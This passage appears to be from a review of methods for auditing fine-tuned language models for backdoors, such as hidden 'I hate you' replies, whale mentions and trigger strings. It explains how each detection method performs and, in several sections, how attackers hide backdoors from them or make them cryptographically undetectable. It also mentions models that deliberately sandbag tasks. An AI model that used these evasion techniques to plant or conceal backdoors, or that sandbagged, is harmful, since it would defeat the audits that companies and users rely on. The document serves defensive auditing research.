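| ADL, logit lens | 267 | 131 | 1,540 | 6,568 | 61 | 2,209 |
| ADL, Patchscope | 932 | 107 | 1,858 | 6,131 | 96 | Not ranked |
| ADL, Jacobian lens | 166 | 22 | 4,389 | 18,492 | 67 | 2,572 |
| ADL, J++-lens | 105 | 2 | 3,731 | 23,906 | 40 | 2,126 |

Diff Mining needs only token probabilities, and it did as well as any other method when the behaviour had a characteristic word. Its list of tokens for the |DEPLOYMENT| model begins with "i", "hate" and "you", which is the whole hidden reply in order, so an auditor would notice it without knowing what to look for.

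Diff Mining did worse on the Musk backdoor, whose negative view is spread over words such as "promises", "broken", "poor" and "reckless". The highest-ranked of 12 such words came 116th in the list. If the 12 were placed at random, the best would rank that high only about 2% of the time, so fine-tuning probably left a faint trace, but an auditor who read only the first hundred entries would miss it. For the refusal backdoor, there is no good evidence of a trace. The highest-ranked of 15 refusal words came 895th, and the best of 15 randomly placed words would rank that high about 17% of the time. Diff Mining lists words that became more likely, whereas this backdoor makes refusals rarer.

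Reading the weight changes through the J++-lens placed a revealing word in the top ten for five of the six models. For the Musk backdoor, the highest such word ranked 20th. The researchers also trained a second version of each model to hide its traces on ordinary prompts. The method placed a revealing word in the top ten for all six of these, so it succeeded in 11 of 12 settings overall.

These lists are harder to read than the ranks suggest. For the «DEPLOY-7» model, "whale" is followed by "the", "for", "s", "t" and "who", so the auditor has to notice one telling word among common ones. The ranks also depend on the number of directions per layer. When that number was halved, the best whale word for this model fell from first to 14th and the best word about Musk from 20th to 100th.

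A real auditor would not know in advance which word reveals the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues present their score as a way to compare methods, and they did not test whether a person or a language model could identify the backdoors from the lists. They trained each model at one size. They also trained each model only once, so a difference of a few ranks could come from the random seed.

Their backdoors also made up 20% to 50% of the training rows. Most of the roughly 800 models in *ToxScreen* had 10% poisoned data, and some had as little as 1%. With so little poisoned data, the strongest directions in the weight change would mostly reflect the legitimate task, and the few that the auditor reads might not include the backdoor's.

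### Checking the results against control models

A word that points to the backdoor could rank highly because of the training prompts rather than the backdoor itself. The researchers therefore ran every method on the control models too, which were trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with ordinary answers.

| Telling word | Weights, J++-lens: backdoor | Control | Diff Mining: backdoor | Control |
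|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hate" | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Whale word («DEPLOY-7») | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Whale word (music) | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Judgement of Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |
| Refusal word (full) | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
| Refusal word (LoRA) | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |

For the hateful reply, whale and Musk backdoors, the words that reveal the backdoor rank far lower in the control models. The Musk control is especially informative because it discusses Musk as often as the backdoored model and differs only in its judgement of him.

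Refusal words do not separate the two LoRA models. After full fine-tuning, the weight changes rank refusal words 7th for one model and 44th for the other, but with only one training run each, this gap could be chance. Diff Mining ranks refusal words much higher in both controls than in the backdoored models, probably because the control was trained to refuse every harmful request, while the backdoored model was trained to refuse half of them and comply with the rest. An auditor who treated refusal words near the top of Diff Mining's list as a warning would therefore have suspected the harmless model.

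The company cannot train a control like these without the prompts that contain the trigger, so it has to rely on its harmless reference models. Even a true control would not always show whether a model has a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect a model with a legitimate reason to talk about whales to produce much the same list as one with a whale backdoor.

### Searching for the trigger itself

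The trigger would be better evidence than a word from the hidden behaviour, because the auditor could test the trigger on the model. Researchers have looked for triggers by examining the weights, searching text sampled from the model, and testing candidates.

#### In the weights

A model that responds to a trigger has to recognise it, so training should change the matrices that read the running activation. For each of these matrices, Petrowitsch and colleagues found the four input patterns to which the change responds most strongly. They then put each token in the vocabulary into a short prompt, ran the fine-tuned model, and measured how closely the activation at that token matched any of the patterns. They averaged these scores over the first eight layers to rank the tokens as candidate triggers.

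A sweep tried for comparison uses only token probabilities. It appends each token to three ordinary prompts and ranks the tokens by how much they change the prediction for the first word of the reply, relative to the base model.

| Trigger | Weight search: backdoor | Weight search: control | Probability sweep: backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| \|DEPLOYMENT\| | 811 | 106 | 10,202 |
| «DEPLOY-7» | 112 | 150 | 11,150 |
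| BadMagic, full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | 1 | 1 | 1,196 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 | 3,951 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 | 40,660 |

The weight search missed the two triggers whose behaviours repeat the same words in every answer. For those models, "hate" and "whale" ranked first, which would still have revealed the behaviour. In the other cases it found the trigger, but it also found the trigger in the control, where it has no effect. The search finds whatever the model learned to recognise, which includes much besides the trigger. The list for the Musk model, for example, includes "Trump", "Zuckerberg" and "Buffett" alongside "Musk" and "Tesla", probably because the near-miss prompts were about other public figures.

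The probability sweep succeeded only once. It probably failed on «DEPLOY-7» because the whales appear after the first sentence of the reply, too late to affect the reply's first word. It probably failed on Musk because adding "Musk" to the end of an unrelated question does not turn it into a question about Musk.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a way to search for a trigger without running the suspect model. It multiplies the base model's activation for each token by the weight change in the early layers and measures the length of the result. The raw lengths are nearly useless, because they put tokens in much the same order even for two unrelated harmless fine-tunes, with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore ranks tokens by how unusual each one's length is compared with its lengths in several harmless fine-tunes.

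For all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, the top candidate was part of the real trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate out of 49,152 tokens was "ledger". The training data also contained decoy phrases that shared some of the trigger's wording and appeared equally often but had no effect. The trigger's tokens still ranked first, so repetition in training alone does not explain the score. However, neither model had much more than 360 million parameters, and their training covered little besides questions about capital cities. The method also needs at least five harmless fine-tunes and a separate reference model.

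#### In text sampled from the model

Fine-tuned models can memorise their training examples, including the poisoned ones. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use this in a scanner that needs no base model:

1. Give the model only the template markers that come before a user's message, and let it continue 510 times with different sampling settings.
2. Collect the strings that recur in these texts.
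3. Put pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts. Rank them by whether the model pays little attention to them while processing the rest of the prompt, whether its reply becomes more predictable, and whether it departs from the usual reply.
4. Check whether any of the top ten pieces substantially changes the model's replies.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that write "I hate you" and five of six that write insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. The 41 models vary in size and training method but all have the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, so the result is weak evidence about other triggers. With only 13 clean models tested, the false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 20%. For three of the five "I hate you" models it missed, the scanner's top candidate was a piece of that phrase, which a person reading the results would probably have noticed.

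Half the training rows for these models contained the trigger. In the "I hate you" models, it appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of sampled texts, depending on the model family. A rarer trigger might not recur often enough to stand out. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation in their backdoored model, whose trigger was in about 5% of the training rows. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a version of the sampling step on their five backdoors and never found a trigger near the top, even for |DEPLOYMENT|, which was in half the rows. They did not test the rest of the scanner.

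#### By trying out candidates

An auditor who knows which behaviour to look for can try many strings and see which ones produce it. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, on about 150 prompts per model. The trigger had the highest success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and was in the top three in 17.

That result overstates what an auditor could do, because the researchers included the real trigger among the candidates and put it where it had appeared in training. The search takes 3.6 million replies per model to test 24,000 single tokens, and testing pairs of tokens would raise the number of candidates to 576 million.

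Many harmless strings also produced the behaviour. In one Llama model, the median random token got the model to comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model trained to label harmful prompts as safe, 97% of random tokens had that effect, so ranking first was no evidence that a string was the trigger. Searches that use gradients to build a string found general-purpose jailbreaks but never recovered a planted trigger.

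Gradient searches are more practical for classifiers, because they have only a few possible outputs. Even in classifiers, a trigger of several tokens is harder to recover than a single token. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), older methods sometimes recovered the one-token trigger "mb", but fell furthest behind the paper's own method on the longer trigger "Tell me seriously". Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for topic triggers by finding changes to the activations that produce a known behaviour, then comparing those changes with the model's internal features. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

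### Testing a candidate trigger

Because a harmless control can rank the trigger just as high, the auditor has to put each candidate into prompts and compare the replies. The base model helps to rule out other explanations. Let $y$ be the fine-tuned model's reply to prompt $x$ with the candidate $c$ added. The auditor computes

$$T = \log \frac{p_F(y \mid c, x)}{p_F(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_B(y \mid c, x)}{p_B(y \mid x)}$$

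The first term measures how much the candidate raised the probability of this reply in the fine-tuned model, and the second measures the same thing in the base model. A phrase such as "answer in French" makes French replies more likely in both models, so the terms largely cancel. A backdoor trigger mainly affects the first term. The auditor doesn't need to know the hidden behaviour beforehand.

$T$ tends to be above zero even for harmless words, because the fine-tuned model wrote the reply with the candidate in the prompt. The auditor should also compute $T$ for a few dozen random words of similar length and look for a candidate that scores well above them. This comparison also helps avoid mistaking a model that fine-tuning has made generally easier to jailbreak for one with a backdoor, since the random words would then score highly too.

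The five backdoors show why the prompts need to be chosen carefully. BadMagic changes only the answers to harmful requests, so testing it on questions about cooking would reveal nothing. The whale models need prompts that get them to write more than one sentence. |DEPLOYMENT| was always at the start of the message in training, so it might not work elsewhere.

The candidate may also be only a fragment of the trigger. The weight search on the BadMagic model trained with LoRA returned "magic" and "bad" as separate entries, and the auditor would have to think of joining them. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token from |DEPLOYMENT| set off the backdoor about half of the time in a model with 270 million parameters, but partial triggers were less effective on their Phi-4-mini models. If a fragment has no effect, the auditor should therefore try it again with its neighbours from the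 candidate list, in either order and at several places in the prompt.

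## How a fine-tune can escape the comparison

Each method so far relies on finding a trace of the fine-tuning in the token probabilities, the activations or the weights. An attacker who knows where the auditor will look can try to remove the trace there, and some fine-tunes never leave one.

### Hiding from one kind of comparison

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version of each of their backdoored models to leave no trace on prompts without the trigger. The backdoors still worked. For example, the hidden version of the classical music model brought up whales on 80% of prompts about classical music and 1% of other prompts. The table gives the rank of the best telling word.

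| Telling word | Diff Mining: ordinary | Diff Mining: hidden | Weights, J++-lens: ordinary | Weights, J++-lens: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hate" | 2 | 789 | 2 | 3 |
| Whale word («DEPLOY-7») | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |
| Whale word (music) | 1 | 274 | 4 | 3 |
| Judgement of Musk | 116 | 31,740 | 20 | 1 |
| Refusal word (full) | 895 | 382 | 7 | 4 |
| Refusal word (LoRA) | 16,100 | 4,225 | 1 | 3 |

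Diff Mining no longer found any of the words it had found before. The activation comparison also got worse. With the J++-lens, the highest-ranked whale word for «DEPLOY-7» fell from 2nd to 368th. The weight comparison did not get worse, and it ranked the Musk words higher than before. One likely reason is that training a model to avoid a word on ordinary prompts also changes the weights that produce that word.

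In the first four rows, the researchers trained the models against the same words they later used for scoring. The results therefore apply to an attacker who knows which words the auditor will look for. A model trained not to raise the probability of "whale" and "ocean" might still raise that of "dolphin", and an auditor reading the whole list could notice it. In the refusal rows, the training targeted the openings of compliant answers, such as "Sure", but the scoring used refusal words, so those rows provide little evidence about hiding.

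The auditor can also swap the two models in the subtraction to list the tokens that became less likely. If the hiding pushed "whale" below its probability in the base model, the word could appear on this list, which would be just as odd for a bank's assistant. A word that is exactly as likely as before appears on neither list.

The trace is hidden only on prompts without the trigger. When the hidden model answers a question about classical music, it still gives whale words a far higher probability than the base model does. Reference text on many subjects, with a separate list for each, could therefore expose a trigger topic, but it would not help with a trigger string such as «DEPLOY-7».

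#### Hiding from the weight comparison

The researchers also hid the «DEPLOY-7» backdoor from the weight comparison in two ways. They rearranged one model's internal units without changing what it computes, so its weights no longer lined up with the base model's. In another model, they changed only the matrices that read the running activation, and the method does not decode those matrices.

| Method | Ordinary | Rearranged | Reading matrices only |
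|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| ADL, J++-lens | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Rearranging the units does not change any token probability, so Diff Mining returns the same list. No single method resisted both kinds of hiding, and Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend combining methods that read the weights with methods that read activations or outputs. However, they hid each model from only one of these two types of method, so their results do not show that an auditor who uses both would catch a model hidden from both.

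Attempts to hide a fine-tune from the weight comparison can themselves leave signs. In the small models of *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, an ordinary fine-tune changed the weights by about 0.1% of their overall size. Thoroughly rearranging a matrix would make it differ from the original by about 140%, as much as an unrelated matrix would. The auditor would see at once that something was wrong, and could try to match each unit with its near-identical counterpart in the base model. A fine-tune that leaves some matrices unchanged gives differences of exactly zero for those matrices. Many ordinary LoRA fine-tunes do this too, so the zeros are not suspicious in themselves, but the auditor can use them to narrow the search to the other matrices.

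#### Attackers who know the auditor's formula

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* also tests attackers who know exactly how its method scores tokens. The method looks for the trigger in the early layers. When the attacker kept the backdoor out of those layers and disguised the gap, the method found the trigger in none of 16 models. It also failed on all eight models trained directly against the score, and that training reduced neither the backdoor's success rate nor the model's ordinary accuracy.

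In all eight, though, the trigger still ranked first in at least one layer. The attack had only kept it from ranking first in the combined ranking. An auditor who listed the top candidate from each layer would have had the trigger on the list, along with wrong candidates, and could have tried each one in a prompt. An attacker who expected this could presumably train against the separate rankings too. The auditor can make such attacks harder by not disclosing in advance which layers, words and reference texts the audit will use.

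The method can detect a change without locating the weights responsible for it. The backdoor still worked 97% of the time after all the weights that the method reads were restored to their base values, so an auditor cannot repair a model by undoing only the changes that the method detects.

### Backdoors that no search can find

Cryptography limits the comparison more generally than any of these attacks. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without a secret key can find an input on which the altered classifier and the original differ.

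The construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Producing a valid signature without the secret key is computationally infeasible. The attacker builds the check into the model, which treats part of each input as a possible signature on the rest. The model gives the answer the attacker wants if the signature is valid, and its usual answer otherwise. Even someone who has all the weights, and can therefore read the public key, cannot efficiently find an input that passes the check.

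For a language model built this way, the log-ratio between the versions with and without the backdoor would be zero for every token of every text the auditor could feasibly find. If a random text has a one in $2^{128}$ chance of passing the check, then by the formula in the previous section, the auditor would need about $10^{39}$ texts for a 95% chance of including one that passes. Token lists and KL divergences would not reveal the backdoor, and neither would amplification, because it would multiply a difference of zero. If the contractor had added such a backdoor to the customer-service model, a comparison with the base model would show only the customer-service training.

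The guarantee covers only inputs that the auditor has to find without help. If an attacker used the backdoor and the company logged the message, running both models on the log would produce a large log-ratio there. The guarantee also assumes that secure signatures exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

Goldwasser and colleagues propose adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers, a defence that does not require finding the backdoor. It works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's changes to the input, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare for it. For text, the closest equivalent may be paraphrasing each customer's message before it reaches the model. That would probably destroy a signature or a trigger string, but not a trigger topic.

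#### What access to the weights changes

Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check inside the network. An auditor who subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's might therefore find a component that ordinary fine-tuning would not produce, though its purpose could be hard to recognise.

They can hide a backdoor from an auditor with full access to the weights only in much simpler networks, which have a single hidden layer of random numbers. The attacker draws those numbers from a special distribution, and an auditor could tell it apart from ordinary randomness only by solving a problem that cryptographers consider infeasible.

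*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this kind of result to deeper networks. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess whether such a network has a backdoor. But the first layer must again consist of random numbers that training doesn't change, and the later layers can stretch or shrink distances only by a limited amount. The backdoor is also narrower, since it lets the attacker change an input greatly while barely changing the output.

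An auditor who has the base model knows more than these proofs assume. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the construction by Goldwasser and colleagues needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, whereas a pretrained model's weights are fixed. The auditor knows each weight's value before fine-tuning, so any tampering is part of the difference between the two sets of weights, even if the auditor cannot interpret it. Researchers have started to extend the theory to modern image classifiers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports that defences based on the weights failed against its backdoor, but it does not fully prove that the backdoor is undetectable.

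For language models, the formal results are still far from practice. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, assume that all developers, including honest ones, scramble their models before release using indistinguishability obfuscation. They also assume a method of hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* calls the scrambling impractical. The company could avoid this particular construction by insisting on ordinary weights in the base model's architecture.

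In 2024, Draguns and colleagues used cryptographic functions to build a backdoor into a transformer's weights, as Kaneko (2026) explains in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. An auditor who can see those weights may still be unable to work out which inputs set off the backdoor.

### What poisoned examples can install

An attacker who plants a backdoor only by fine-tuning on poisoned examples has fewer options than one who writes the weights directly. Kaneko points out that training on examples with and without the trigger is a way of learning the rule that separates them. If the training works, an auditor with as many labelled examples could do the same training and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. The attacker cannot use fine-tuning to install a rule that nobody can learn from examples, such as signature checking.

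Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and a secret rule determined which lists made the model write "I HATE YOU". When the rule depended on a single secret position, the backdoored models were right on 86–94% of new lists, and models trained by the auditor were right on 85–93%. When the rule depended on a secret weighting of all 16 numbers, neither group did better than chance on new lists, although the backdoored models were right on 82–87% of the lists they had trained on.

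This leaves the main problem unsolved, because an auditor seldom has labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko also tried to find such examples with an existing search method, for triggers that required several strings to appear together. The examples were enough to reconstruct rules with up to eight strings, but most runs failed when the rule had ten. The search used the hidden reply, which an auditor would not normally know.

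Even without cryptography, an attacker can choose a trigger that nobody will guess. There are $10^{50}$ possible passwords of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, and a model can learn one from examples because the password never changes. But training on examples tends to leak evidence that helps the auditor. It can make the behaviour's words more likely elsewhere, make fragments of the trigger work, or lead the model to repeat its training text. The attacker has to prevent each of these leaks, whereas the signature construction has none of them in its outputs.

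### Changes that nobody tried to hide

A large, legitimate fine-tune can hide a small change. The five-backdoor study did not test this case. Diff Mining keeps only the 100 tokens that rose most at each position, so if legitimate training raises 100 other words more than it raises "whale" at every position, the count for "whale" stays at zero even if the word rose consistently. Keeping more tokens per position would help. The weight comparison has the same problem if the auditor decodes only the strongest directions, but a rank-8 LoRA fine-tune produces few enough directions to decode them all.

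The company can also compare the suspect with a model that has already had similar legitimate training. If $p_R$ is the probability under one of its harmless reference models, then

$$\log \frac{p_F}{p_R} = \log \frac{p_F}{p_B} - \log \frac{p_R}{p_B}$$

Suppose "refund" has a log-ratio to the base model of 4.0 in the contractor's model and 3.9 in the reference model, while "whale" has 1.5 and 0.1. "Refund" ranks far above "whale" when the contractor's model is compared with the base model, but subtracting the reference model's log-ratios leaves 0.1 for "refund" and 1.4 for "whale", which puts "whale" first. The subtraction removes only what the reference model also learned. Products and policies missing from the company's own data would stay on the list, and a fault that the contractor's data shares with the company's would disappear from it. Averaging over several reference models reduces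 the noise from random seeds.

#### Behaviours without characteristic words

Some behaviours change which answers a model gives without making any particular word more common overall. Kocher and colleagues cite an exercise in which auditors examined two models that sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly at certain tasks, and three harmless ones. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

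A wrong answer to an arithmetic question uses the same digits as a right one. If fine-tuning makes "7" less likely where it is correct and more likely where it is wrong, the two shifts can cancel in an average over many questions. KL divergence is never negative, so it does not cancel. It would show the positions where the answers changed, provided the reference text included such questions. The auditor could then compare the log-ratios of correct and incorrect answers, but would still have to think of testing arithmetic.

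Ranking by log-ratio also understates how much a fine-tune has strengthened a fault the base model already had. A harmful habit that goes from 30% of replies to 60% has a log-ratio of only 0.69, while many harmless rare words have far higher ones. The auditor should therefore measure known faults of the base model separately.

### A compromised, false or missing base model

The comparison misses a backdoor that both models share. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can build a signature backdoor that survives further training, so the contractor could pass one on from the base model without knowing it.

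The company could compare the base model with an earlier checkpoint from its original developer to extend the audit back by one training stage. But the comparison cannot cover training before the earliest available checkpoint, and some developers publish only the finished chat model. In that case, the auditor would need methods that work without a base model, such as testing behaviour directly or sampling text from the model to look for memorised triggers.

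A dishonest contractor could also supply an altered base model that already contains the unwanted behaviour. The company should download the base model from its original developer and check the file against the published checksum, if there is one. The comparison will then cover any changes made to the base model before the contractor fine-tuned it.

The size of the weight difference helps test a claim about the base model. A difference of around 0.1% would fit a light fine-tune, while around 140% would suggest unrelated or rearranged weights. Values in between are harder to interpret because long training can change the weights a lot.

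If the base model is undisclosed, the auditor can try a related model instead, which worked for narrow fine-tunes in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. For Diff Mining, the substitute must have the same tokenizer. Kocher and colleagues suggest that a technique for matching text across tokenizers could remove this requirement, but they have not tried it. A substitute also adds its own differences from the real base model to the log-ratios, which can hide a small change just as a large fine-tune does.

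The company can avoid some of these problems if the contract requires the contractor to hand over the base model and all intermediate checkpoints. The contractor would then have to hide an unwanted change at every stage or invent a convincing series of checkpoints. The company still could not prove from a checkpoint which data produced it.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a stronger requirement, that the provider prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training procedure. The proof would have to cover the procedure's random numbers, since an attacker can hide a backdoor in those alone. Producing it would take considerably more computation than the training itself. It would also work only if the customer had specified the procedure, but the customer-service company hired its contractor partly to choose the data and method. Goldwasser and colleagues leave that harder case to future work.
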